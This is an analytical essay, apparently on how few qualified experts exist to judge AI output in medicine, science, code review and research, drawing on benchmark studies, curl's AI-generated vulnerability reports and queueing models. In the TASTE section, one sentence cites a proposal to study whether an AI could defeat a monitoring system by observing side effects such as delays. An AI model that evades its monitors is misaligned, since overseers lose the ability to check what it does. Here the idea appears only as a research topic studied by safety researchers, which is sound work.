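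Clearer cases might slightly reduce disagreement among physicians. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds that physicians disagreed, but accounted for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. For instance, a physician who doesn't know whether the patient is pregnant has to guess what a good response would contain, and another physician may guess differently. Real medical uncertainty made no detectable difference.

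Borgohain and Mariathas also found no effect of judging within one's own specialty. The test was weak because they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had graded. Still, the result is plausible for criteria like these. Most doctors know when chest pain needs an ambulance, and family and internal medicine together accounted for about 41% of the prompts. Most doctors may therefore be qualified to judge medical advice at this level.

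### Counting one subfield

Far fewer people can judge a plan for an unusual operation. Suppose a model writes a plan for repairing an aneurysm, a dangerous swelling, in the part of the body's main artery where the vessels to the kidneys and gut branch off. The surgeon has to line the artery with a tube that has a separate branch for each vessel.

The United States has roughly 4,000 vascular surgeons. If one in ten regularly does this kind of repair, and one in ten of those 400 is free and willing to help, there are 40 possible judges. If the patient also has an inherited disorder that weakens the artery wall, and one in ten of the 40 has treated enough such patients to know how the plan should change, only four are left. These fractions are assumptions, and surgeons who do the most difficult repairs probably see more than their share of these patients, so the true number could be several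 times higher.

A general panel of physicians may contain nobody suitable. If HealthBench's 262 physicians were divided evenly among 26 specialties, there would be about ten in each. On the same assumptions, one of the ten vascular surgeons would do the operation regularly, and there would be only a one-in-ten chance that the panel included a surgeon who also knew the disorder. Language can narrow the choice further. AiNews reports that the panel spoke 49 languages between them, but judging a Swahili conversation about this operation would require a surgeon who reads Swahili.

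Laboratory science has the same difficulty when a task crosses several subjects. Judging an answer about the cervical tumour without a rubric requires knowing how to analyse gene activity across tissue, how cervical cancers behave, and which targeted drugs are realistic options. Many people have one of these skills, but far fewer have all three. A developer could divide the work among several specialists. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes asking each specialist only to rule out wrong answers in their own specialty, but somebody still has to decide whether the whole recommendation makes sense.

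### What specialists spend on AI-written analyses

Developers use automatic grading so that they need fewer such experts. In the tumour task, an automatic grader applies a rubric of 18 criteria, with points for findings such as the missing immune cluster. LifeSciBench has 19,020 criteria, or about 25 per task. To test the automatic grading, Liu and colleagues asked independent specialists to score a sample of AI responses with the same rubrics.

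Using a sample saved a lot of time. The team tested five models on 750 tasks, which produced at least 3,750 responses. At one minute per criterion, a specialist would need about 1,600 hours to score 3,750 responses, and much longer if they had to open the data files and repeat the analysis.

Writing and checking the tasks was slow too. Each accepted task went through at least two rounds of expert review, and the organisers required either a verifiable answer or at least 90% agreement among specialists. This requirement makes grading fairer, but it also excludes questions that specialists disagree on, including many at the frontier of research.

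About 87% of the 453 outside reviewers strongly agreed that the tasks reflected real work, but only 77% strongly agreed that they rested on sound evidence. This may be because an experienced scientist can recognise a realistic task quickly but has to read papers and examine data to check its evidence.

A comparable project, *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026), took 7,380 hours of expert time and $336,000 to create 405 questions about the results of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. That is about 18 hours and $830 per question, even though other scientists had already published the answers. The experts had to find a suitable paper, describe the experiment without giving away its result, collect the background knowledge and write the answer key. Two rounds of specialists then checked everything.

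### Waiting for the result

Sehwag and colleagues also tested how well specialists can predict the results of experiments. They recruited a separate group, three-quarters of whom had doctorates, and matched them to questions in 33 narrow subfields. They predicted only about 20% of the results correctly.

They were much better at recognising which results they could predict. They were right about 5% of the time on questions they said only an experiment could answer, and about 80% of the time on those where they were most confident that no experiment was needed. The latter group must have made up at most a quarter of the questions, because otherwise the overall score would have been higher than 20%.

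Judging an untested AI hypothesis is close to predicting an experiment's result, whereas a specialist judging a finished paper has the data. On most of these questions, a specialist's opinion would have been a poor substitute for the experiment.

The fifteen models in the study, which have since been superseded, scored between 14% and 26%. Their confidence was almost unrelated to whether they were right, but they did better on the questions that specialists had called predictable. A developer could therefore ask specialists to sort AI predictions into those worth judging without an experiment and those that need a laboratory test. This would take little expert time, but it would not speed up the experiments.

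Some experiments take days, but others take years. Laboratory mice live for two or three years, so testing whether a drug lengthens their lives takes about that long. A claim about patients' survival ten years after an operation takes at least ten years to test directly. Recruiting more specialists shortens the time needed to read the results, but does not make these experiments run faster.

A laboratory with enough space could start ten three-year mouse studies every month and, from the fourth year onwards, finish ten a month. But results that arrived in December 2026 would be about ideas from late 2023, when the best GPT-4 system scored 39% on GPQA. They could still be valuable to medicine, but they would come far too late to help train a current model.

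Developers who can't wait for hypotheses to be tested might train on specialists' opinions of which ones are plausible. Specialists can give those opinions in an afternoon, and training on them would probably filter out many bad ideas. But the reward model would then tend to give low scores to surprising hypotheses that are true, which are the ones a laboratory would most like to have.

Another way to avoid the wait is to use experiments that are already finished, as Sehwag and colleagues did. They used only papers published after March 2025, so that the models they tested would not have learned the results in training, and they turned off web search. Researchers can then check a model's answers against real results immediately, but only on questions that scientists have already chosen to investigate. Later models may have been trained on those papers, so testing them requires new questions.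 At 18 hours per question, another 400 would again take more than 7,000 hours of specialists' time.

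## How many people can judge changes to a large codebase?

Whether a change to a large codebase is good depends on the rest of that system, which most programmers have never seen. Judges are plentiful for a small program with a well-defined job, because the world has tens of millions of programmers and they can run the program to see what it does. In science, judging a result can mean waiting three years for mice to age.

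Suppose a company's billing software waits two seconds before it retries a failed payment. The company asks an AI agent to speed up the checkout, and the agent removes the wait. The new code is shorter and faster, and it passes every test, so an experienced programmer from another company would probably approve it. Nobody wrote down the reason for the wait, but an engineer who works on the billing software remembers adding it years ago because one bank blocks any shop that retries too quickly.

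An outside programmer may be more skilled than the people who maintain a system, but can't learn its history in the hour or so that a company allows for a review. The qualified judges are therefore mostly the system's maintainers, who also decide which changes to accept.

### Patches that passed the tests

Automated tests, which developers use as verifiable rewards, check only behaviour that somebody thought to test. A test could have caught the missing wait if its writer had known about the bank. It is harder to test for a kind of security hole that nobody on the team has considered.

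The evaluation organisation METR asked maintainers to review AI-written code, to find out how often code that passes the tests is good enough to merge into a project. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) uses SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. For each issue, the model writes a patch (a set of edits), and an automated grader runs tests on the result.

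Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models. Most of these patches had passed the tests. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch (accept it into the project) or ask for changes. They also reviewed 47 patches that people had written and the projects had merged years earlier. METR did not tell them which patches came from AI.

The maintainers accepted about 68% of the human patches. They accepted between a third and a half of the AI patches that had passed the tests, depending on the model. METR adjusted for the maintainers' strictness by dividing the models' rates by 68%, and still concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing AI patches.

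Some of the refusals were for poor code quality, such as long-winded code or code that ignored the project's conventions. Other refused patches had passed the tests but broke something elsewhere in the project or didn't properly fix the original problem.

As models improved from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, fewer patches failed the tests, but more passed them and fell short only on code quality. This left more of the remaining judgment to the maintainers.

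These results probably understate what AI can do now. The newest models in the study date from 2025, and each had only one attempt, whereas the human patches had already gone through maintainer review and revision. METR says better prompting might fix many of the faults.

The changes were also small, with human patches altering about 17 lines on average, so the study is weak evidence of how maintainers would judge a redesign that touches hundreds of files. METR didn't compare the maintainers with skilled outsiders either, so it didn't measure how much knowing the projects helped the maintainers.

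The maintainers refused nearly a third of the human patches, but most of their objections were probably minor. They rated about 85% of those patches as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable.

Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that the tests submitted with a change are often written to check that particular change, so they can reject a different solution that works just as well. This was rare in METR's sample, where maintainers reviewed some patches that had failed the tests and found a valid patch for only one of 27 issues. But people had already screened SWE-bench Verified to remove unfair tests.

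### How many people know the code

Researchers use a measure called the truck factor to estimate how many people a project depends on. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (2019) defines it as the smallest number of developers who would have to quit, or be hit by a truck, before the project got into serious trouble.

Researchers can't directly observe what a developer knows, so they infer it from the project's record of changes. Avelino and colleagues proposed a widely used method in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (2016). It scores each developer's knowledge of each file, adding points if they created the file and for each change they made to it, and subtracting points for changes by other people. Creating a file counts for about as much as seven later changes. The algorithm then removes developers one at a time, starting with the one who knows the most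 files, until more than half of the files have no expert left. The truck factor is the number of developers removed.

Avelino and colleagues applied the method to 133 popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found that 65% had a truck factor of one or two. In an earlier study from 2010, Ricca and colleagues also found that the 20 open-source projects they measured typically relied on a few people, according to *Myth* (2024), which examines what happens when projects lose their core developers.

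Losing those people is not always a disaster. Avelino and colleagues surveyed developers from 62 projects, and those from 24 (39%) agreed that their project would be in trouble without the people the algorithm had identified. A developer of the game engine openage said the project would be "kind of unmaintained" if its two main developers left. But a Bitcoin developer thought losing either of two leading contributors would be serious but not fatal.

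In 315 of the 1,932 popular projects in the 2019 study, every developer counted in the truck factor had left at some point, and 128 of those projects survived because new people took over. Newcomers can evidently learn a codebase well enough to run it, although most of the abandoned projects didn't find anyone to take over.

The truck factor is only a rough guide to the number of qualified judges. It leaves out people who review a lot of code but write little, and those who know one part of the system very well. It can also include people who wrote much of the code long ago and have since forgotten it. A fix confined to a single file needs only a judge who understands that file and whatever depends on it. For a change that affects the whole design, a typical popular project might have between one and half a dozen qualified judges.

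AI-written code will make the measure less reliable. If an engineer submits 50 files that an agent wrote, the record of changes may credit the engineer with creating all of them. The algorithm would then count the engineer as an expert on code they might never have read. A project's truck factor could therefore rise even as fewer people understand the code.

These small numbers matter less if an AI developer only wants general training data on software. It can recruit maintainers from hundreds of projects and ask each to judge changes to their own code. METR found its four maintainers by sending unsolicited emails, and they covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. But a company can't use maintainers from other projects to judge its agents' changes to its own billing system.

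### Lines written and lines read

A maintainer can carefully read only a limited amount of code. In 2006 the software company SmartBear published a study of about 2,500 code reviews at Cisco Systems, covering 3.2 million lines. When reviewers read more than 450 lines an hour, they found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases. They also found fewer defects per line once a change was longer than 200 to 400 lines, and their attention flagged after about an hour.

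The study can't show what share of the defects reviewers missed, because nobody knew how many there were. Reviewers may also have sped up on code with fewer defects, and SmartBear sold a tool for code review. Still, a few hundred lines an hour is a reasonable estimate for ordinary code, though someone checking a subtle change to a security feature would go much more slowly.

The amount of code to review has grown much faster than that. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, reports figures from Anthropic's October filing for its public share offering. Anthropic's model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. From July through September, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. The filing says engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing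 code line by line.

The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* gives a much lower, earlier figure: Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If both figures count the same thing, output per engineer rose more than fivefold in a single quarter. Montoro notes that the filing doesn't define a contribution, so they may not. Some of the extra code may not be useful, but reviewers still have to read it.

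Suppose ten engineers each produced 100 lines of code a day in 2024 and now direct agents that produce 45 times as much. Two maintainers know the whole system, and each can review 300 lines an hour for ten hours a week.

| | 2024 | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines per engineer per week | 500 | 22,500 |
| Lines from the whole team per week | 5,000 | 225,000 |
| Hours needed to review them | 17 | 750 |
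| Hours the two maintainers have | 20 | 20 |
| Share they can review well | All | About 3% |

In 2024 the maintainers could read all the code with three hours to spare. With agents writing code, the maintainers would need more than eight months to review one week's output.

Much of that code may not need careful review, because agents write many throwaway scripts and experiments in which a mistake may do little harm. But even if the maintainers could safely ignore nine lines in ten, reviewing the rest would take them 75 hours a week. The other eight engineers could help, though they would be judging parts of the system they know less well. AI reviewers can also find bugs, and Anthropic already uses Claude to review code as well as write it.

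Another option is to judge something shorter than the code. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) studied how non-experts can direct a model that builds websites. They mostly scored the written requirements for each site, reasoning that reviewing a large codebase takes substantial expertise and a requirements document is much easier to assess. These scores can show whether the model understood what the user wanted, but not whether the finished code works correctly. For example, the requirements for a shop could correctly include refunds, but the code might still pay each refund twice.

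### curl's six maintainers

A small group has to judge a large volume of AI-assisted work on curl, an open-source program that transfers data over networks. Curl has hundreds of thousands of lines of code and perhaps thirty billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and online services. Stenberg (2026), in *The 2026 curl team*, says that six people assess its security reports and make the project's decisions. Stenberg, who founded curl almost thirty years ago, is one of them. Team members are unpaid volunteers, although some work on curl full time because companies pay for support.

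Outsiders send the curl team reports of possible security flaws, and in 2025 many of these were AI-written nonsense. Stenberg's slides for the talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) describe one in which the reporter blamed a nonexistent function for a crash that had never happened. On 1 February 2026, the team stopped paying rewards for reports.

The reports then improved. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) says that by April almost all of them involved AI, but most were very good. About 15% or 16% described real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024, and many others described ordinary bugs. They also arrived at about twice the 2025 rate. In an informal poll, people from the Linux kernel, Firefox, Python and many other projects reported the same trend.

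Good reports take longer to judge than bad ones. A maintainer can reject a report about a non-existent function almost immediately. But a report may correctly describe a bug that no attacker could exploit, and a maintainer can only recognise this by understanding how curl is supposed to behave and how other programs use it. Stenberg estimates that assessing an issue takes hours to days, while the fix is usually quick.

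The curl project received about ten new reports a day for several days in October, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of 24 October 2026. If that rate continued and each report took four hours, the six maintainers would each spend about 47 hours a week on reports. Duplicates would reduce the total, but this estimate leaves no time for reviewing other changes or developing curl.

The team has had to limit what it reviews. In July, it refused all security reports except those covered by paid support contracts. The maintainers used some of the time this freed to review proposed features that had been waiting (Stenberg, 2026, *What the bliss taught us*). The same people handled both, so time spent on security reports had delayed other reviews.

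Since 26 October, the team has required people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that this lets anyone help assess the reports and write up the flaws. However, attackers can also read the reports before a fix is ready. The team still handles more serious flaws in private, but in recent years it could quickly tell that over 90% of submissions did not reach that level. Judging how serious a reported flaw could be is evidently much faster than checking whether the report is correct.

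After a steep rise in changes made with AI, the team also limited each contributor to two open pull requests (proposed changes to the code) at a time. Stenberg suspects that some contributors don't understand the code their agents produced. Someone who writes a patch by hand normally understands it before review, but the maintainer may be the first person to understand a patch written by an agent.

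On 5 November the curl team received a single automated email with 45 claimed vulnerabilities from OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that searches important open-source projects for security flaws. curl had asked to join the service. Many findings came with a suggested patch, and there were programs to reproduce the faults, so a competent outsider could probably have confirmed that many of the bugs were real. Deciding which were security flaws required more knowledge of curl. By Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of 14 November 2026, the team had confirmed five as vulnerabilities and considered almost all the others to be just bugs. The scanner had also reported 23 ordinary bugs, which the team had not yet analysed when Stenberg (2026) wrote *curl on OSS-Scanner* on 18 November.

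## How often do qualified experts agree, and what does disagreement cost?

The maintainers in METR's study rejected nearly a third of the human-written patches that their own projects had accepted years earlier. Someone may have made a mistake in the original review or in the study, the project's standards may have changed, or two good engineers may have wanted different things from the same code. The rate of disagreement doesn't show which of these happened.

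Agreement is how often judges give the same verdict, and accuracy is how often their verdicts are right. Judges can agree and still be wrong. For example, a panel that knew no number theory might unanimously prefer a proof with a false lemma to a correct one. Disagreement doesn't always mean that someone has made an error, either. Two referees who disagree about whether a lemma is true can't both be right, but if they disagree about whether the theorem is important or dull, they may just have different tastes.

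### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Measuring judges' accuracy directly requires the right answers, which nobody may have for a frontier task. Under certain assumptions, researchers can instead infer accuracy from how often judges agree, which requires only a second opinion.

Suppose two judges decide which of two outputs is better. One output really is better, and each judge picks it with probability p. If their errors are independent, both judges are right with probability p² and both are wrong with probability (1 − p)². They agree in either case, since there is only one wrong choice, so their rate of agreement, a, is

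a = p² + (1 − p)²

For judges who do at least as well as chance, solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

If the judges agree 70% of the time, each judge is right about 82% of the time. Accuracy is higher than agreement because a mistake by either judge usually makes them disagree. Agreement of 50% would mean that both were guessing.

Shared errors make this estimate too high. Suppose every specialist misjudges the same tenth of the proofs, and on the rest each specialist is right 89% of the time, with independent errors. Each is right 80% of the time overall. But two specialists agree on about 82% of the proofs, because they always agree on the ones that everyone misjudges, and the formula converts this into an accuracy of 90%.

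The formula also fails when there is no right answer. If half the specialists in a field care most about novelty and the other half about practical use, two chosen at random may agree only half the time. The formula would count their verdicts as guesses, even if each specialist would give the same verdict on a second reading.

### What a majority vote buys

Developers can reduce random errors by asking several experts and taking the majority verdict. If three experts are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time (all three are right in 51.2% of cases and exactly two in 38.4%).

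The table extends this to larger panels, assuming each judge needs ten hours per proof. The last column uses the example in which all the judges are wrong about the same one proof in ten.

| Judges per proof | Expert hours per proof | Majority is right, with independent errors | Majority is right, with shared traps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 30 | 90% | 87% |
| 5 | 50 | 94% | 89% |
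| 11 | 110 | 99% | 90% |

If judges' errors are independent, the first two extra judges raise accuracy by about ten percentage points, and the next two raise it by less than five. In the case where the same items mislead every judge, no panel of any size can exceed 90% accuracy.

Panels reduce the number of proofs that scarce experts can judge. The twenty willing specialists in the earlier example could judge ten proofs a week working alone, but only two if five of them read each proof. A developer using panels of three can save time by calling in the third judge only when the first two disagree. If each judge is right 80% of the time, that happens for 32% of proofs, so the average proof needs 2.3 judges instead of three, and the final verdicts are just as accurate. But the third judge can't start until the first two have finished, so disputed verdicts take longer.

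### Professionals comparing professional work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, gives a measure of agreement on long, realistic tasks. It tested models on work from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and industrial engineering. People from the relevant occupation compared unlabelled work by a model and a human professional, although the style sometimes revealed which was the model's.

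Graders took over an hour on average to make each comparison. A grader's first comparison on a particular task averaged 109 minutes, about a quarter of the 404 minutes a professional needed to do the task.

The professional graders agreed with each other 70.8% of the time, and an automated grader based on GPT-5 agreed with them 65.7% of the time. These figures give half credit when one grader calls a tie and the other picks a winner, so they aren't quite the agreement rate in the formula. If we ignore that difference, the professionals' accuracy would be about 82%. The automated grader, if its errors were independent of theirs, would have to be right about 74% of the time to agree with them as often as it did. The five-point gap in agreement may therefore reflect a gap of about eight points in accuracy.

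Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell apart from a professional's. Experts will probably agree less often as models approach expert level, even if the experts are just as careful. When Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review cases that GPT-5 had lost, those experts judged the model's work better in 23% of their ratings.

Such errors make it harder to measure a model's ability. If graders are right 82% of the time, a model whose work is better in 60% of cases will appear to win only about 56%. Its lead over an even split shrinks from ten points to just over six, so detecting that lead takes about 2.4 times as many comparisons. For the main results, three graders judged each of a model's three attempts at 220 tasks, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. At an hour each, that is roughly 2,000 hours of professionals' time.

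These were ordinary professional tasks in occupations that employ many people. On research tasks, a developer may not be able to find three graders for each attempt.

### Two committees and the same papers

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS has twice tested how consistently its expert panels judge research. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) describes the 2014 test, in which the programme chairs sent 170 of the 1,678 submitted papers to two separate committees. They split the reviewers at random and divided the area chairs, who oversee the reviews, by hand so that both committees covered the necessary subjects. Each of these papers had at least three reviewers and an area chair on each committee, and its authors replied to the two sets of reviews separately.

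The committees reached different decisions on 43 of the 166 papers in the final comparison, or 25.9%. The conference repeated the experiment in 2021, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports disagreement on 23.0% of papers. The review process apparently did not become less consistent as the field grew.

The two committees disagreed on only 23% of papers, partly because both rejected most papers and so would often have agreed by chance. Two committees that accepted papers at random at the 2021 acceptance rate of 22.7% would disagree on about 35% of them. The real committees disagreed about a third less often than that, much like the physicians in HealthBench.

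The disagreement affected a larger share of accepted papers. If the two committees accepted equal numbers, about 11.5% of all papers were accepted by the first and rejected by the second, and another 11.5% were rejected by the first and accepted by the second. Each committee would therefore have rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

The formula for accuracy is misleading here. Agreement on 77% of papers would imply that each committee was right 87% of the time, but the formula would also rate the lottery as 77% accurate. It assumes that judges are equally good at recognising good and bad work, but a lottery that rejects most papers is right about most of the bad ones and wrong about most of the good ones.

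The committees agreed even less about which papers were outstanding. At the 2021 conference, one committee chose 29 papers for talks and spotlights and the other chose 25, but only three papers were chosen by both. AI developers may want experts to pick the best of several good research ideas, which seems to be harder than rejecting weak ones.

Reviewers at such a conference judge a paper's novelty and importance as well as its correctness. That may explain some of the difference from First Proof, whose referees mainly had to judge correctness and, when they disagreed, mostly gave neighbouring grades.

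### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

Judging a proposal is harder still, because nobody has done the research yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studied how well experienced researchers and AI models judge proposals for AI safety research. One proposal was to measure whether observing side effects such as delays could help an AI defeat a monitoring system.

The team used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. It recruited ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field and assigned four to each question. The researchers first scored their assigned proposals alone, from one to five, and stated their confidence. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

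The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, a total of ten minutes per proposal. One reader of *TASTE* doubted on the forum LessWrong that this was long enough to form a considered opinion. Even at that pace, the scoring and discussion took about 90 researcher-hours.

Before the discussions, researchers choosing between two proposals for the same question agreed with colleagues in the other pair only 53% of the time, little better than guessing. Afterwards, overall agreement was 49%. Among strongly confident judgments, though, agreement was 59% before discussion and 68% after. This improvement is uncertain because the 68% comes from only 65 of the 353 comparisons.

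If one proposal in each pair were better and experts made errors independently, 53% agreement would imply an accuracy of about 62%, and 68% agreement would imply 80%. But the 68% figure covers fewer than one comparison in five, so a developer who keeps only confident verdicts gets better labels but discards most of the experts' work.

Baig and colleagues filtered the judgments further to make the benchmark. They kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident about both and had scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the official answer for the pair. They also let no proposal appear in more than ten pairs. This left 92 pairs, many of which combined proposals for different questions.

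The team estimated that other experienced researchers would match the official answers 77% of the time. For each proposal, it randomly chose the score of one of the two researchers who had not discussed the proposal with the person behind the official answer. The two scores in a pair could therefore come from different people, one of whom might be a stricter marker. A more direct comparison, using only researchers who had scored both proposals, gave 83% but covered just 50 of the 92 pairs.

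The best model in the August study, Claude Fable 5, matched the official answers 60% of the time, and most of the others scored close to the 50% expected by chance. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points. The models did poorly partly because their judgments depended too much on how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions against this. When the researchers hid the question, the models scored 17 points higher on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

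Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, but both scored near chance on TASTE. Baig and colleagues still think future models could close the gap with human researchers.

These scores measure agreement with particular researchers, so even a model with perfect judgment might not score 100%. If the official answers and the other researchers were equally accurate and made independent errors, 77% agreement would mean that each was right about 87% of the time, and a model with perfect judgment would also score about 87%. The true limit may be higher, because the official answers come from people who were especially confident.

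### Disagreements that more experts can't settle

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions to find out why the researchers disagreed, and used a language model to sort the reasons. The last column of the table is inferred from these reasons, since the study didn't test whether larger panels would remove them.

| Cause of disagreement | Share | Would more experts help? |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Yes |
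| One researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work | 9% | Yes, if they can talk to each other |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | Little; the proposal needs clearer writing |
| It was unclear how far the proposals answered the question | 5% | Little; the judges need clearer instructions |
| They had different expectations about how a technique or a future AI would behave | 23% | Only partly |
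| They weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently | 21% | No |
| Other reasons | 19% | Unknown |

Extra readers can correct most misreadings, because different people are unlikely to misread the same sentence in the same way. Gaps in knowledge are harder to fix by voting. If only one judge in five knows that somebody has already tried the idea, the other four will outvote that judge unless the judges discuss it first. Misreadings and gaps in knowledge together account for about a quarter of the disagreements.

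Different expectations about what will work account for nearly another quarter. A larger panel gives a better estimate of what the field expects, but the whole field can be wrong. Specialists in *SciPredict* correctly predicted only about 20% of experimental results. An experiment can settle some of these disputes. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested research judgment this way on eight problems in AI development. Models and human experts designed a series of experiments, a separate AI agent carried them out, and the results determined the score.

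Sherburn estimated that the best human expert needed 2.3 times as much computing for experiments as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). A model can therefore be good at some kinds of research judgment even if models as a group do poorly at predicting experts' preferences. But TasteVal gave the models and experts the same problems, so it didn't test whether they could choose problems worth solving.

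Experts who disagree about which problems matter may still disagree after every experiment is finished. Suppose 60% of the specialists in a field prefer one proposal and 40% prefer another because their priorities differ. A random panel of three would pick the more popular proposal about 65% of the time, and a panel of 101 would pick it about 98% of the time. The larger panel would give a much more consistent label for training a reward model, but the minority would not be mistaken, and the developer would still have to decide whether the majority's priorities were the right ones to train on.

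## How many judgments can a pool of experts supply, and how quickly?

A developer who asks experts for verdicts needs to know both their throughput, the number of verdicts they supply in a given time, and their latency, the time from a request to its verdict. A pool can do well on one and badly on the other. A large panel that met once a year might judge hundreds of proofs in a week, but a proof finished the day after the meeting would wait nearly a year.

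### Thirty specialists, five verdicts a week

Suppose N experts each give h hours a week, one judgment takes t hours, and each verdict combines the judgments of k experts. Then

verdicts per week = N × h / (t × k)

If N experts each give h hours a week, the pool has N × h hours available. If a judgment takes t hours and k experts judge each piece of work, one verdict uses t × k hours, so the pool supplies (N × h) / (t × k) verdicts a week. For example, 30 specialists who each give five hours a week supply 150 hours. If a judgment takes ten hours and three specialists judge each piece of work, each verdict uses 30 hours. The pool then supplies five verdicts a week, or 260 a year if everyone works all 52 weeks.

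| Change to the example | Verdicts per week |
|---|---|
| No change | 5 |
| 60 specialists instead of 30 | 10 |
| Five hours per judgment instead of ten | 10 |
| A third judge only when two disagree (each judge right 80% of the time) | 6.5 |
| One judge per verdict | 15 |
| All the work is in one of ten subjects, with three specialists in each | 0.5 |

Using one judge per verdict triples the output but gives up the accuracy that a majority vote adds.

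The formula also assumes that any three specialists can judge any piece of work, which is rarely true on frontier tasks. The 30 referees whom Abouzaid and colleagues recruited formed ten panels of three, one for each problem. With the example's figures, each panel supplies one verdict every two weeks, so the pool reaches five a week only if the work arrives evenly across all ten subjects.

Thirty hours per verdict may be too high an estimate. The June verdicts took about 12 hours of expert time each, and at that rate the example pool would supply about 12 verdicts a week. But First Proof's solutions were probably easier to judge than real discoveries would be.

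How experts spread their hours also affects how long a judgment takes. A specialist who gives five hours a week needs two weeks for a ten-hour reading, even if nothing else is waiting. First Proof avoided this by asking its referees for two whole days. Testing ended on October 5, and First Proof scheduled the results for October 14, nine days later. The June batch also took nine days from the end of testing to publication.

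These times exclude the months of preparation and the gap between batches. The next batch will run in the first half of January 2027, so a developer who finished a model in mid-October would wait almost three months. The June and October batches together produced about 84 verdicts, which the example pool would supply in about four months.

### Clearing 372 results

Queueing theory has a simple rule, called Little's law, that connects throughput with waiting. In a system where arrivals and departures balance over the long run, the average number of items in the system equals the average arrival rate multiplied by the average time each item spends there. Since items leave as fast as they arrive, this gives

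waiting time = backlog / throughput

Little's law holds for any order of review and almost any pattern of arrivals. In the example, 30 specialists working in threes have ten proofs under review at once. They finish five a week, so each proof spends 10 / 5 = 2 weeks under review, which matches the time a specialist needs to read one.

OpenAI's October release reported progress on 372 open problems. If the example pool could judge all of them, it would need about 74 weeks at five problems a week. Specialists who started on the day of the release would finish in March 2028 if they had nothing else to judge.

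Little's law describes long-run averages rather than a single burst of work, so the 74 weeks are the time needed to clear the pile, or the wait for a new proof added to the end. The average proof in the pile would wait about half as long.

The specialists could begin with the results that lack a complete Lean certificate. Leech and colleagues reported that about 42% came with one, which leaves about 216 for the specialists to read in full. That would take 43 weeks, plus the time needed to confirm that the certified statements match the original problems.

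The model worked much faster. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result used as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, while a verdict in the example takes 30 hours of expert time. A company can also run a model on hundreds of problems at once, but a specialist reads one proof at a time.

### Waiting at 90% load

Experts can have a long queue even when they work fast enough, on average, to keep up. The simplest model of this has a single server, meaning one person or team that deals with one item at a time. Here the server is one panel of three specialists who take two weeks on average to judge a proof. If s is that average service time and ρ is the panel's utilisation, the share of the time it is busy, then

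average time from request to verdict = s / (1 − ρ)

The formula follows from Little's law. When a new proof arrives, the panel already has L others on average. Each takes s on average to finish, and then the new proof takes s as well, so its average total time is T = s + L × s. By Little's law, L is the arrival rate multiplied by T. The arrival rate multiplied by s is ρ, so T = s + ρT, which rearranges to the formula.

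This derivation requires that proofs arrive independently and at random, at a steady average rate, and that reading times follow an exponential distribution. Under that distribution, most reading times are short, a few are very long, and the time a panel has already spent on a proof doesn't help predict how much remains. The panel must also take proofs in the order they arrive, with none withdrawn.

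| Panel's load | Verdicts per year | Average time to a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13 | 4 weeks |
| 80% | 21 | 10 weeks |
| 90% | 23 | 20 weeks |
| 95% | 25 | 40 weeks |
| 99% | 26 | 200 weeks |

When the panel is busy 90% of the time, a verdict takes ten times as long as the reading. Raising that share from 80% to 95% gains the developer about four verdicts a year but makes each verdict take four times as long. Delays grow because specialists can't use the idle time in quiet weeks to read proofs that arrive together later. A developer who wants quick verdicts therefore has to keep specialists available who often have nothing to read.

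At 100% load or more, the queue keeps growing and the formula no longer applies. This happened to the two software maintainers who had 20 hours a week for 750 hours of reviewing.

Reading times may be less variable than the model assumes. If every proof took exactly two weeks, the average time to a verdict at 90% load would be 11 weeks instead of 20. But proofs may also arrive much less evenly than the model assumes. OpenAI published its manuscripts all at once, and a burst like that produces longer queues than the same number of proofs arriving independently.

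Specialisation causes more delay than either. Suppose there are ten panels, each 90% busy. If each can judge only its own subject, the average proof takes 20 weeks. If any panel could take the next proof from a shared queue, the average would be a little over three weeks, because a proof would wait only when all ten panels were busy. The number of specialists, their hours and their yearly output are the same in both cases.

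### How many labels training takes

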